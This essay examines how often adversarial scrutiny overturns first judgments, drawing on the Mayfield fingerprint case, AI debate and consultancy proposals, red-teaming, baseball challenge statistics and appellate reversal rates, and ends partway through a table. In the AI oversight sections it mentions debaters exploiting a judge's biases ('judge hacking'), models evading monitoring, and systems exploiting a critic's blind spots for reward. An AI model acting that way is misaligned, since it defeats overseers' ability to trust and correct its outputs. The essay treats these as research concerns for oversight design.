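# How often adversarial scrutiny overturns a first judgment, and what this means for AI oversight

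## What is adversarial scrutiny, and why does AI oversight rely on it?

Adversarial scrutiny is the examination of a conclusion by someone whose task or interest is to show that it is wrong. Defence lawyers do this when they cross-examine witnesses, as do hackers hired by a company to break into its own network. Courts have relied on it for centuries. Since 2018, AI researchers have also proposed using it to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Its value depends on whether it changes wrong conclusions, and a fingerprint error from 2004 shows how hard that can be.

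On March 11 of that year, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of the fingerprints on the bag to other countries. At the FBI Laboratory, an examiner named Terry Green ran one print through a database, compared it with the candidates the computer returned, and settled on the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs what followed.

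John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, verified the match three days after Green made it. On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Green and his unit chief, Michael Wieners, looked again and stood by the match, and Wieners flew to Madrid to defend it. On May 6 the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, meaning someone whose testimony a court needs and who might flee. His lawyers attacked the match in court, and the judge let them pick an expert to examine it. They chose Kenneth Moses from three names the FBI Laboratory had recommended, according to the Office of the Inspector General's chronology. Moses testified on May 19 that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched it to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification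 and apologised.

Green's match was the *first judgment*, the conclusion already in place when scrutiny begins. Massey gave it a *second reading*, a repeat examination by someone with no duty to oppose the first judgment. The Spanish comparison was also a second reading, by a different laboratory. Only Mayfield's lawyers supplied adversarial scrutiny, since only they needed the match to fail, and Moses, the expert they picked, agreed with the FBI. Neither Massey nor Moses carried out a *blind review*, in which the reviewer does not know the first judgment. Moses later described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The FBI stood by the match for five weeks despite the Spanish doubts, and the match was overturned only when a better suspect was found.

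Courts, laboratories, journals and AI developers all use some version of this arrangement, but differences between the versions affect how often a challenge succeeds. A challenger who wants to win will look harder for a flaw than a colleague doing a routine check. A decision-maker who knows the first answer may lean towards it. Unless the truth comes out, nobody can tell whether the challenge overturned the right judgments.

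| Setting | Does the challenger want to win? | Does the decider know the first answer? | Does the truth become known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal appeal | Yes | Yes, the appeal is against it | Seldom |
| Fingerprint verification | No | Usually | Seldom |
| Author's reply to a peer review | Yes | Yes, it is the reviewer's own | Seldom |
| AI debate experiment | Yes, by design | The judge may start with a belief | Yes, researchers pick questions with known answers |
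| Red team | Yes, by assignment | Yes, it is often the decider's own plan | Sometimes, if a failure appears in use |

The last column is the most awkward. When the Office of the Inspector General assessed the causes, it could compare the FBI's reasoning with the true source ridge by ridge because Spain had found Daoud. It noted that investigators of mistaken identifications often don't know the true source.

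### Two expectations about challenge

Common-law courts, first in England and later in America, have expected contest to expose error. John Henry Wigmore, an early twentieth-century American scholar of evidence law, put this belief most famously when he called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He admitted that lawyers often abused it but thought it was still valuable. Cross-examination can expose error because the opposing lawyer has a motive to find the weak point in a story and the witness has to answer on the spot. Witnesses who expect hard questions also have reason to be careful beforehand. The law professor Jules Epstein finds that judges still treat cross-examination as sufficient, and not merely necessary, for testing many kinds of evidence.

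*Cross-Examination*, from Louisiana State University's law school, points out that this belief assumes lawyers know enough about a technical subject to recognise the truth when they hear it. A lawyer who cannot follow the chemistry may question a chemist for days without finding the mistake.

The opposite expectation is that reviewers mostly *ratify*, meaning they uphold a judgment because someone has already made it, without checking its merits. The FBI Laboratory's procedures gave some reason to expect this. Verifiers knew that a colleague had already declared a match. If a verifier disagreed, the dispute went to a supervisor, whose ruling could imply that one of the two had made an error. Wieners told the Office of the Inspector General that he had not had to resolve any such dispute since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. The Office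 thought this could mean either that examiners who know someone will check their work are careful enough to leave nothing to dispute, or that verification is not screening out much.

Mayfield's case is weaker evidence for ratification than it first appears. A panel of fingerprint experts that the FBI convened thought that knowledge of Green's conclusion had tainted the later examinations, and it recommended blind verification. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his examination of the print. But the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had kept Massey from objecting. Massey had waited for the original ink prints before deciding, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion. Moses, who had no colleagues at the FBI to please, made the same mistake. Up to ten features of Mayfield's finger lay in nearly the same arrangement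 as features of Daoud's, so a reviewer who did not know Green's conclusion might have made it too. Blind review is useful because if a reviewer who does not know the first answer repeats the error, deference cannot be the cause.

### Oversight of systems that know more than their overseers

An AI system's answer to a question is also a first judgment, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. In much of current training, a person makes that decision. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the people scoring cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, which is easier than being truthful. *Scalable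 oversight* refers to methods that people or weaker models use to supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks for an AI system to copy. They can't perform others but can still judge the result, such as whether a robot has done a backflip. In the hardest cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. A system could point them out, but its criticism might also be flawed, and someone would then have to point that out. Extending this process leads to debate, in which one system makes an argument, another attacks it, and they continue until a person has enough information to decide. Irving told Quanta Magazine, in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that the idea began as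 a variant of Christiano's work on splitting hard questions into easier ones.

### The debate proposal

The simplest version has two AI agents and a human judge.

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
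5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

The debates are a training method. After training, the system can stop after step 2 and answer without a debate, on the theory that agents that have learned to expect a good opponent will give answers that would hold up against one.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, a problem the judge had not thought of. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side believes nothing more it says would change the judge's mind. Alice and Bob have followed only one line of objection and reply through a very large tree of possible arguments, but if both chose their strongest moves,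 that line is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can learn which of two professionals is probably stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

The mathematical case for adversarial scrutiny is that an opponent should let a limited judge settle more problems. Let H(q, x) be the judge's verdict, true or false, after hearing answer x to question q. A lone agent succeeds if some answer x makes H(q, x) true. With an opponent, there must be some x for which H(q, x, y) is true for *every* reply y that the opponent could make. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every". A judge who can make only quick checks and hears one agent can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues show that the same judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if the debate is long enough and perfectly played.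 PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes, and computer scientists generally believe it is much larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose Alice states how many primes are in a range too long for the judge to search, and how many of them are in its lower half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, Bob again picks a part with a wrong count, and they repeat this until one number is left. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about twenty halvings, and the judge only has to check whether the last number is prime. The proposal presents such results as analogies, and they assume perfect play and a judge whose final check is correct.

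With human judges, the method depends on a premise that Irving and colleagues state explicitly, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hope this is true because a lie has to fit the facts around it. In one of their examples, two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. The honest debater says that a certain spot is a cat's green eye, and the liar, who is arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would continue above or below the spot, so the liar now needs a second lie to protect the first. A critic needs to find only one flaw anywhere in the liar's story. If the premise holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

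Whether the premise holds is an empirical question, and the proposal treats it as one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon raised two doubts: whether the premise holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *judge hacking* for the second problem, in which AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases and can then win debates without being right.

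Unlike in a trial, no agent in a debate has to defend an assigned side, so none is forced to lie. Experimenters, however, usually assign one debater the wrong answer to test the method. Irving and colleagues still thought courts were the most useful comparison, because experts there also explain technical matters to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. They wrote that knowing when legal argument does and doesn't reach the truth would help in designing debates.

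### Consultancy and red-teaming

Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy* to test what an opponent contributes to a debate by removing the opponent. A single expert argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. Half the time, the expert must defend the wrong answer. The expert may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge sees the same amount of argument in consultancy as in debate. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person deals with one knowledgeable source that may be misleading them.

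Consultancy is also close to how people ordinarily use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The resemblance is imperfect, because a consultant is assigned to defend a false answer half the time and a chatbot is not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore uses a consultancy that has no critic but does not force anyone to argue for a false answer. This is a fairer test of what a critic adds, since debate can look good merely because the consultant was told to mislead.

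*Red-teaming* means assigning people or AI systems to find failures in a model or plan before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. An AI red team might try to make a model give instructions for a weapon, or look for situations in which it evades monitoring. The team then reports to the developer, who decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it as it is. There is usually no neutral judge, and the report often goes to the people who made the plan.

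### What ratification would do to both

Debate can improve on a judge's unaided opinion only by changing the judge's mind when the judge is wrong. The risk is that it will instead confirm the judge's first judgment. Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start, asking whether one debater could argue a judge out of a false belief if the other debater had opened by stating it. They had in mind *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Experimenters therefore often record what judges believe before the debate begins, and Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start out wrong.

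If a judge always sided with his or her first answer, the honest agent would lose every debate in which that answer was wrong, however good its rebuttal, and training would reward the agent that repeated the mistake. Over many debates, both agents would learn to guess what the judge believes and say it. Debate was supposed to fix this problem in RLHF, but the judge's mistakes would now carry more authority because they had won a debate. The problem could also affect safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines how debate might support such a case, but if the judges never changed their minds, the case would rest on their original opinions.

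Red-teaming fails in a simpler way when managers have already decided to release a model and uphold that decision whatever the team reports. The model is no safer than before, but the developer can now say that a red team has examined it. Customers and regulators may take that as evidence of safety, and the developer's own staff may relax other checks. Still, a developer that goes ahead after a red-team exercise has not necessarily ignored the findings. Some plans are sound and ought to survive a challenge, so counting reversed decisions is not enough to detect ratification.

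## What does an overturn rate show, and what does it hide?

The *overturn rate* is the share of examined judgments that scrutiny changes. It is often the only number available on how well a court, a laboratory or a red team checks its work. It depends on three quantities, and very different combinations of them can produce the same rate.

Let *e* be the share of first judgments that are wrong. The *catch rate*, *s*, is the share of wrong first judgments that scrutiny overturns. The *false reversal rate*, *f*, is the share of correct first judgments that it overturns. Then:

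overturn rate = e·s + (1 − e)·f

The first term counts reversals that corrected a mistake, and the second counts reversals that created one. The overturn rate alone gives one equation with three unknowns.

Suppose two laboratories each issue 1,000 reports and have all of them reviewed. At Laboratory A, 100 reports are wrong. Reviewers overturn 60 of those and 18 of the 900 correct ones, so the catch rate is 60% and the false reversal rate is 2%. At Laboratory B, 300 reports are wrong. Reviewers there also overturn 60 wrong reports and 18 correct ones, so the catch rate is only 20%. Both laboratories have an overturn rate of 7.8%, but after review Laboratory A has 58 wrong reports (40 that reviewers missed and 18 that they wrongly overturned), while Laboratory B has 258.

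An overturn rate near zero, like the FBI Laboratory's, is just as hard to interpret. Either *e* is very small, or the reviewers approve whatever they receive, so *s* and *f* are both close to zero.

### When scrutiny adds errors

Before scrutiny, the share of wrong judgments is e. Afterwards it is e·(1 − s), the mistakes that survived, plus (1 − e)·f, the new ones. Scrutiny therefore reduces error only if

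e·s > (1 − e)·f

In words, more than half of the reversals have to be right. Laboratory A passes easily, with 60 good reversals out of 78.

The condition is hard to meet when mistakes are rare. For example, an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 10 wrong. A critic attacks every answer, and the judge has the same catch rate (60%) and false reversal rate (2%) as Laboratory A's reviewers. The judge overturns 6 of the 10 wrong answers but also about 20 of the 990 correct ones, so the number of wrong answers rises from 10 to about 24.

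| Out of 1,000 judgments | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before scrutiny | 100 | 300 | 10 |
| Wrong ones overturned | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| Correct ones overturned | 18 | 18 | about 20 |
| Overturn rate | 7.8% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| Wrong after scrutiny | 58 | 258 | about 24 |

Rearranging the condition gives the break-even error rate, e = f / (s + f). For these reviewers it is about 3.2%, so review does harm when fewer than about 32 first judgments in 1,000 are wrong. As an AI system becomes more accurate, its overseers need a lower false reversal rate to avoid making things worse.

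This arithmetic assumes that each question has only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong answer always gives the right one. With more than two, a reviewer can replace one mistake with another. The arithmetic also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If leaving a wrong judgment in place does *w* times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the condition becomes w·e·s > (1 − e)·f, and the AI system's review is worthwhile once w is above 3.3. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. A court that took this ratio literally would accept the extra errors from the review if they were all wrongful acquittals.

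### Challenged cases are not typical cases

So far the reviewers have examined every judgment. In most real systems, someone chooses which judgments to contest, and that choice can almost entirely determine the overturn rate.

The law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). A trial is expensive, so two parties who agree on the likely result will usually settle. A defendant who was plainly at fault pays, and a plaintiff with a hopeless claim drops it. The cases that go to trial are mainly those close enough to the legal dividing line that each side can believe it will win, and these split about evenly. If the courts moved the line in favour of defendants, the parties would settle the cases that had become easy and go to trial over those near the new line, and plaintiffs would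 still win about half. An observer could therefore learn almost nothing from the win rate about where the line was, or about the disputes that settled.

The prediction of an even split depends on both sides having about the same amount at stake. A company that fears setting a precedent will settle its weak cases and win most of those it fights. Appeals can also depart from an even split. Appellants in the United States succeed in fewer than 10% of cases, according to *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell, 2026).

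Baseball now offers an unusually clean example because a camera system can check the umpire's call. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. Strikes help the pitcher's team and balls help the batter's. Since the start of the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher in a Major League Baseball game has been able to challenge the call, and the camera system then decides. According to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, the zone is 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system upholds the umpire. The system has a stated margin of error, but ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) had counted only a dozen challenges to pitches that fell within it.

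Players challenged 10,557 calls during the 2026 season and the machine overturned 5,686 of them, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). That figure covers only the calls players chose to challenge, so it is neither the umpires' error rate nor the share of their mistakes that players caught. In 2025, the last season without challenges, umpires got 92.83% of calls right and missed 10.9 a game, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. That implies about 152 calls a game and an error rate of 7%. Challenges in 2026 overturned about 2.3 calls a game. If umpires missed as many calls as in 2025, players caught roughly a fifth of the mistakes, and the overturn rate across all calls was about 1.5%. The catch rate is only an estimate, since umpires may have called the zone differently once players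 could challenge them.

The 54% overturn rate depends heavily on how much a team loses when a challenge fails. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* gives a formula for how sure a player should be before challenging, which values a lost challenge at 0.2 runs. If overturning the call would gain V runs and the player thinks the call is wrong with probability p, challenging is worthwhile when p·V > (1 − p)·0.2, or when p is greater than 0.2 / (0.2 + V). For a call worth 0.3 runs, that threshold is 40%. A team that follows the formula will therefore lose many of its challenges on important pitches and still be right to make them. If the league gave teams unlimited challenges, players would challenge when they were less sure, and the overturn rate would probably fall while the catch rate rose.

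Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season up to mid-June, partly supports this. Players won 58.9% of their challenges on the first pitch to a batter, but 38.3% on a full count, when one more ball or strike ends the batter's turn. They won 55.1% with the bases empty and 41.3% with the bases loaded. But when Baseball Reference sorted challenges by how much the moment could affect the game's result, the rate fluctuated between 51% and 57% over most of the range and dropped clearly, to 46.5%, only at the very top. Umpires may also take more care over important pitches, which would lower the rate even if players didn't change what they contest.

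The overturn rate also depends on who makes the challenge. Over the full season, catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Umpires may account for part of the gap between catchers and batters. Catchers contest called balls and batters contest called strikes, and FanGraphs found that umpires' accuracy on pitches inside the zone had fallen four years running, which left more wrongly called balls for catchers to challenge. Pitchers contest the same kind of call as catchers, so their lower success rate evidently comes from choosing their challenges less well.

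Baseball's older video reviews, which cover other kinds of call, had an even wider gap. The Associated Press' *Half of MLB video review challenges led to overturned calls* reports that in one season officials overturned 50.2% of the calls that clubs challenged, but only 20.2% of those that umpires chose to review themselves. Clubs have a reason to save their challenges for calls they expect to win, whereas umpires may just want to make sure. Of the 628 club challenges that failed, officials confirmed the original call in only 240. In the other 388, the call stood because the video was inconclusive, which does not show that the call was correct.

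A challenger can also have a higher success rate than another but correct fewer mistakes. William Contreras of Milwaukee challenged more calls than any other catcher in 2026, 185, and won the most, 105, a success rate of 57%. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia had the best rate among catchers with at least 75 challenges, 81%, but got fewer calls changed. Baseball Savant therefore also tracks how much each player gained as a share of what he could have gained, which includes every wrong call that went against him while his team still had a challenge left. The average for catchers in 2026 was 40%, measured in runs. This is much closer to a catch rate, and the league can calculate it only because the cameras also track the pitches that nobody challenges. A developer that judged its red team by its success rate, the share of its objections that management accepted, would encourage the team to raise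 only the objections it was sure to win.

### Improvement without reversals

The prospect of scrutiny can also prevent mistakes. A judge who expects a losing party to appeal has a reason to get the decision right, and any mistake the judge avoids never appears as a reversal. The economist Steven Shavell developed this argument in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006). In his theory, the threat of appeal keeps judges' decisions close to the correct one. It does so at little cost, because judges who can foresee which decisions would provoke an appeal will avoid making them, and few appeals take place. In a 1995 paper, Shavell had argued that appeals make use of what the parties know. If an appeal costs money and succeeds more often when the judge has made a mistake, the people who appeal will be those with good grounds.

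The threat of scrutiny lowers e in the formula. Suppose Laboratory A's examiners become more careful because they know that someone will check their work, and the number of wrong reports falls from 100 to 20. With the same reviewers, the overturn rate falls from 7.8% to about 3.2%, and the number of wrong reports left after review falls from 58 to about 28. A manager who watched only the overturn rate might miss this improvement and conclude that the reviewers had become less strict.

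The best evidence that reversals change later first judgments comes from Norway. *Feedback and Learning* (Bhuller and Sigstad, 2025) finds that after an appeals court reversed a trial judge's sentence, the judge's likelihood of imposing prison in later cases changed. Norwegian courts assign cases at random, both at trial and on appeal, and some appeal panels reverse more readily than others. Whether a sentence meets a strict or a lenient panel is therefore a matter of luck, so the reversal must have caused the change. Simply comparing reversed judges with other judges would be misleading, because the reversed judges may have been harsher to begin with or had harder cases.

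This is good evidence that judges respond to being overruled, but it doesn't show whether their later sentences are better. They may have learned something about the law, or only what appeal panels like. If the panels are usually right, learning what they like has much the same effect as learning the law.

*Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which the prospect of appeal makes first judgments worse. The trial judge and the appeals court want the same outcome in every case, but neither is certain of the facts. The losing party decides how hard to search for a mistake, and a richer party searches harder. A judge who is unsure who should win and strongly dislikes being reversed can lower the risk by ruling for the richer side, since the poorer side will mount a weaker appeal. Appeals can also lead judges to put less work into a case. Earlier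 models had found that appeals keep errors to a minimum, but Hübert points out that they assumed either that judges don't mind being reversed or that the two sides are evenly matched. Neither assumption is very realistic. About a quarter of the civil cases filed in American federal courts in 2016 had a plaintiff without a lawyer, and only about 3% had a defendant without one.

Hübert's model shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often. It also shows that Shavell's argument holds only if being right is the surest way to avoid a reversal. The same condition applies to an AI system trained against a critic. If the critic misses certain kinds of mistake, the system can earn its reward by making them.

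### Four ways to find the catch rate

To estimate a catch rate, an overseer needs some information, from a source other than the reviewers being tested, about which first judgments were wrong.

Sometimes later evidence settles whether a judgment was right, as it did in Mayfield's case and when DNA tests disproved old convictions. Researchers can then count how many of the judgments now known to be wrong had survived an earlier challenge. If later evidence also confirms some first judgments that reviewers had overturned, researchers can estimate the false reversal rate in the same way. These estimates have a selection problem too, because later proof tends to turn up in particular kinds of case, such as crimes that left biological traces, and scrutiny may work better or worse in other cases.

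An overseer who can't wait to find out which judgments were right can use *planted errors*, known mistakes put into the work on purpose. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate for that kind of mistake is about 60%, with a fairly wide margin of error because the sample is small. Mixing in sound work lets the overseer measure the false reversal rate as well. But realistic mistakes are hard to invent. A wrong number planted in a report may be easier to spot than a wrong assumption that the report's author believed.

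Independent repeat decisions can be used to estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss, without planting errors. Two reviewers examine the same work, and neither sees the other's findings. Suppose that Ana finds 30 real mistakes, Ben finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. Ana found 20 of Ben's 40, which suggests that she catches about half of all the mistakes. The total is then about 30 × 40 / 20 = 60. Between them they found 50, so about 10 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss things independently. If Ana and Ben overlook the same mistakes, both will look better than they are.

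Disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum for their average error rate, even when nobody can confirm a mistake after a reviewer points it out. If two reviewers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question in 10% of cases, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%.

The last design uses chance to vary who reviews a case or what the reviewer knows. Random assignment, as in Norway, makes reviewers comparable. If one panel reverses 10% of its appeals and another reverses 20% of a similar set, the two would have disagreed in at least a tenth of cases. Researchers need a further assumption to decide which panel is right. Yosh Halberstam of the University of Toronto found that larger panels of high-court judges in American states reverse more often than smaller ones. Halberstam's conclusion that larger panels decide worse depends on the assumption that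 high courts are right more often than not.

An experimenter can learn more by varying what reviewers are told. Suppose reviewers examine a set of old fingerprint comparisons. Half of them, chosen at random, are told that the first examiner declared each pair a match, and the other half that the examiner declared each pair a non-match. One of those judgments is wrong for every pair, so one group has an error to catch and the other has a correct judgment to uphold. Adding the two groups' overturn rates therefore gives s + f, even if nobody knows which prints matched. The total would be 100% if reviewers ignored what they were told and zero if they always ratified it. If one group overturned 10% of the supposed matches and the other overturned 25% of the supposed non-matches, the total would be 35%, and the catch rate could not be higher than that. A laboratory could run this test on closed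 cases, but hardly on live ones, because it involves giving examiners false conclusions.

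## How often do appeals courts reverse, and do they catch wrongful convictions?

DNA tests give researchers an unusual way to estimate how many wrong judgments courts catch. Brandon Garrett's *Judging Innocence* (2008) studies the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. Courts had already reversed the convictions of about one in seven of those whose appeals left a written decision. That figure is easier to interpret alongside what appeals courts look for and how often they reverse in general.

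### What an appeal reviews

Appeals judges decide whether the trial judge made a legal mistake, such as letting the jury hear evidence that the rules exclude. They read the *record*, meaning the transcript, exhibits and rulings from the trial. They hear no witnesses and usually accept no new evidence. If the defence lawyer did not object to a mistake at the time, the judges will normally correct it only if it is very obvious.

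The *standard of review* determines how far appeals judges must defer to the trial court. They decide pure questions of law afresh. A trial judge's finding of fact stands unless it is clearly wrong, and a discretionary ruling, such as whether to admit an expert, stands unless it was unreasonable. A jury's verdict gets even more protection. Under the Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Jackson v. Virginia*, a defendant who argues that the evidence was too weak must show that no rational juror could have convicted on it, even reading all of it in the prosecution's favour. The usual justification is that the jurors, unlike the appeals judges, watched the witnesses testify.

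Even a proven mistake may not lead to a reversal, because of the *harmless error* rule. Suppose a trial judge let the jury hear a confession that the police had obtained unconstitutionally. The conviction stands if the prosecution can show beyond a reasonable doubt that the confession did not contribute to the verdict. In principle, courts ask how the mistake affected that particular jury. Garrett notes that they may instead ask whether the rest of the evidence outweighs the error, although the Supreme Court has cautioned against this.

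A low reversal rate is therefore partly by design. An appeals court could catch every legal error and still uphold the conviction of an innocent person whose trial followed the rules. It could also rightly order a new trial for someone who is guilty. An appeals court's catch rate depends on whether a "wrong" judgment means that the trial was unlawful or that the person convicted was innocent.

### Reversal rates from 4% to 71%

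In the year to September 2025, federal appeals courts reversed 7.9% of the appeals they decided, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-5*.

| Type of federal appeal | Decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil cases between private parties | 5,602 | 11.5% |
| Civil cases involving the US government | 1,363 | 11.4% |
| Criminal | 6,962 | 7.5% |
| Decisions of government agencies | 2,454 | 6.2% |
| Prisoner petitions not involving the US government | 3,237 | 4.7% |
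| Bankruptcy | 648 | 4.3% |
| Prisoner petitions involving the US government | 1,444 | 3.9% |

The criminal figure is misleadingly high because it includes the appeals court for the District of Columbia, which reversed in 153 of its 176 criminal cases. Most of those reversals probably resulted from the clemency President Trump granted in January 2025 to people convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, not from mistakes at trial. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Glenn Allen Brooks* (2025), for example, the judges threw out the conviction and told the trial court to dismiss the case as moot, without finding an error. Without the D.C. Circuit's cases, the criminal rate is 5.4%, close to the 5.8% in U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* for the year before.

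The official method also understates reversals a little, because it counts partial reversals as affirmances and includes dismissed appeals in the total. Without the dismissals and the D.C. court, the reversal rate in criminal appeals is 6.7%. The other regional courts apply the same federal law, but their rates ranged from 2.7% in the Eighth Circuit to 16.8% in the First, which decided only 155 such appeals.

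Appeals from state civil trials succeed far more often. Eisenberg and Heise (2015), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?*, examined 8,872 trials in 141 counties, which led to 646 concluded appeals. Courts reversed in 40.9% of the appeals brought by defendants and 21% of those brought by plaintiffs. Their earlier study, *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?* (2009), found almost the same gap, 41.5% against 21.5%, and reported that losing parties appealed about 12% of verdicts. Appeals still change few verdicts. Of the trials in the 2015 data that reached a decision on appeal, courts reversed 33.1% of the jury trials and 25% of the judge-only trials, or roughly 2% of all the trials in the sample.

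Eisenberg and Heise tested two explanations for the defendants' advantage. Appeals judges may suspect that juries are too generous to plaintiffs and so look harder at verdicts for plaintiffs, or defendants may choose stronger cases to appeal. The data gave some support to both. Either could explain the advantage even if trial courts did not make twice as many mistakes against defendants as against plaintiffs.

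Much of the difference between civil and criminal appeals probably comes from who has a reason to appeal. A company that has lost a civil trial must pay its lawyers to appeal, and it can often settle instead. Someone facing years in prison usually has a publicly funded lawyer and little to lose, so many weak appeals go ahead. Most federal defendants also plead guilty, so there is no trial in which a judge could have made a mistake, and many give up most of their right to appeal as part of the plea deal. Prisoner petitions typically come even later, often from people without a lawyer.

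At the other extreme, the US Supreme Court has reversed 71.4% of the decisions it has reviewed since 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*. The rate is high because the Court chooses its cases, and four justices must vote to hear one. It doesn't mean that lower courts get most cases wrong.

### The death-penalty figure

People often misread death-penalty cases in a similar way. *A Broken System* (2000), by the law professor James Liebman and colleagues, reported that courts had found serious error in 68% of the American death-penalty judgments they fully reviewed between 1973 and 1995. State courts overturned 47% of the judgments, and federal courts then overturned 40% of the surviving judgments that reached them. Since 40% of the remaining 53% is about 21%, the total is 68%.

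Barry Latzer and James Cauthen criticized the total for combining overturned convictions with overturned death sentences, and argued that most of the reversals affected only the sentence. The calculation also combines rates from different groups of cases. It assumes that judgments still awaiting federal review would be overturned as often as those that had completed it, although the completed cases were older. Some reversals followed Supreme Court rulings that changed the law on death sentences, so they are weak evidence of how carefully the original trial judge had worked.

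Despite these objections, a court did decide in each reversal that the judgment could not stand. But the 68% is a rate of legally defective judgments, mostly defective sentences, so it doesn't estimate how many people on death row were innocent. Garrett reports from the same research that 7% of the people whose death sentences were overturned were later found not guilty of the capital crime at retrial.

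Death-penalty cases are probably reversed so often because they have a separate sentencing trial, in which further mistakes can occur, and because prisoners facing execution have every reason to use each round of appeals. Judges may also be less willing to overlook an error when the punishment is irreversible.

### The appeals of 200 innocent people

Garrett's study covers people cleared by DNA, from Gary Dotson in 1989 to Jerry Miller in April 2007. Nearly all had been convicted of rape, murder or both, and only nine had pleaded guilty. Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 79% of them. Forensic evidence had supported 57% of the convictions, informants' testimony 18% and false confessions 16%.

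Courts had given written reasons in the appeals of 133 of the 200 people, and the study's reversal rates cover only those 133. A case counted as a reversal only if a court threw out the conviction and granted a new trial before the DNA test that cleared the person, and no higher court undid that order.

To find out whether the resulting rate was unusual, Garrett set aside the 12 death-penalty cases and matched each of the other 121 with a case in which no DNA test had settled guilt or innocence. The matched case came from the same state, involved the same crimes and had a decision in the same year. Garrett took the first such case in a legal database, and checked only afterwards whether a court had reversed it. For example, he matched Ronnie Bullock, who was serving sixty years in Illinois for raping a nine-year-old girl, with Daniel Holland, who was serving sixty years there for rape and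 kidnapping.

| Group | Cases with written decisions | Reversed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exonerees | 133 | 18 | 14% |
| Exonerees sentenced to death | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Other exonerees | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| Matched comparison cases | 121 | 12 | 10% |

The exonerees won one case fewer than the comparison group, but they should have won more often if appeals courts were good at recognising innocent people.

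Winning an appeal did not by itself clear any of the 18 either. New juries convicted 12 again, and DNA tests exonerated the other six before their retrials. Ronald Cotton won a new trial in North Carolina because the judge at his first trial had excluded evidence that the victim of a similar attack had identified a different man. The second jury convicted Cotton again.

### What the innocent argued

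Most exonerees did not directly attack the evidence that had convicted them, and those who did rarely won.

| Claim on appeal | Exonerees who raised it (of 133) | Exonerees who won on it |
|---|---|---|
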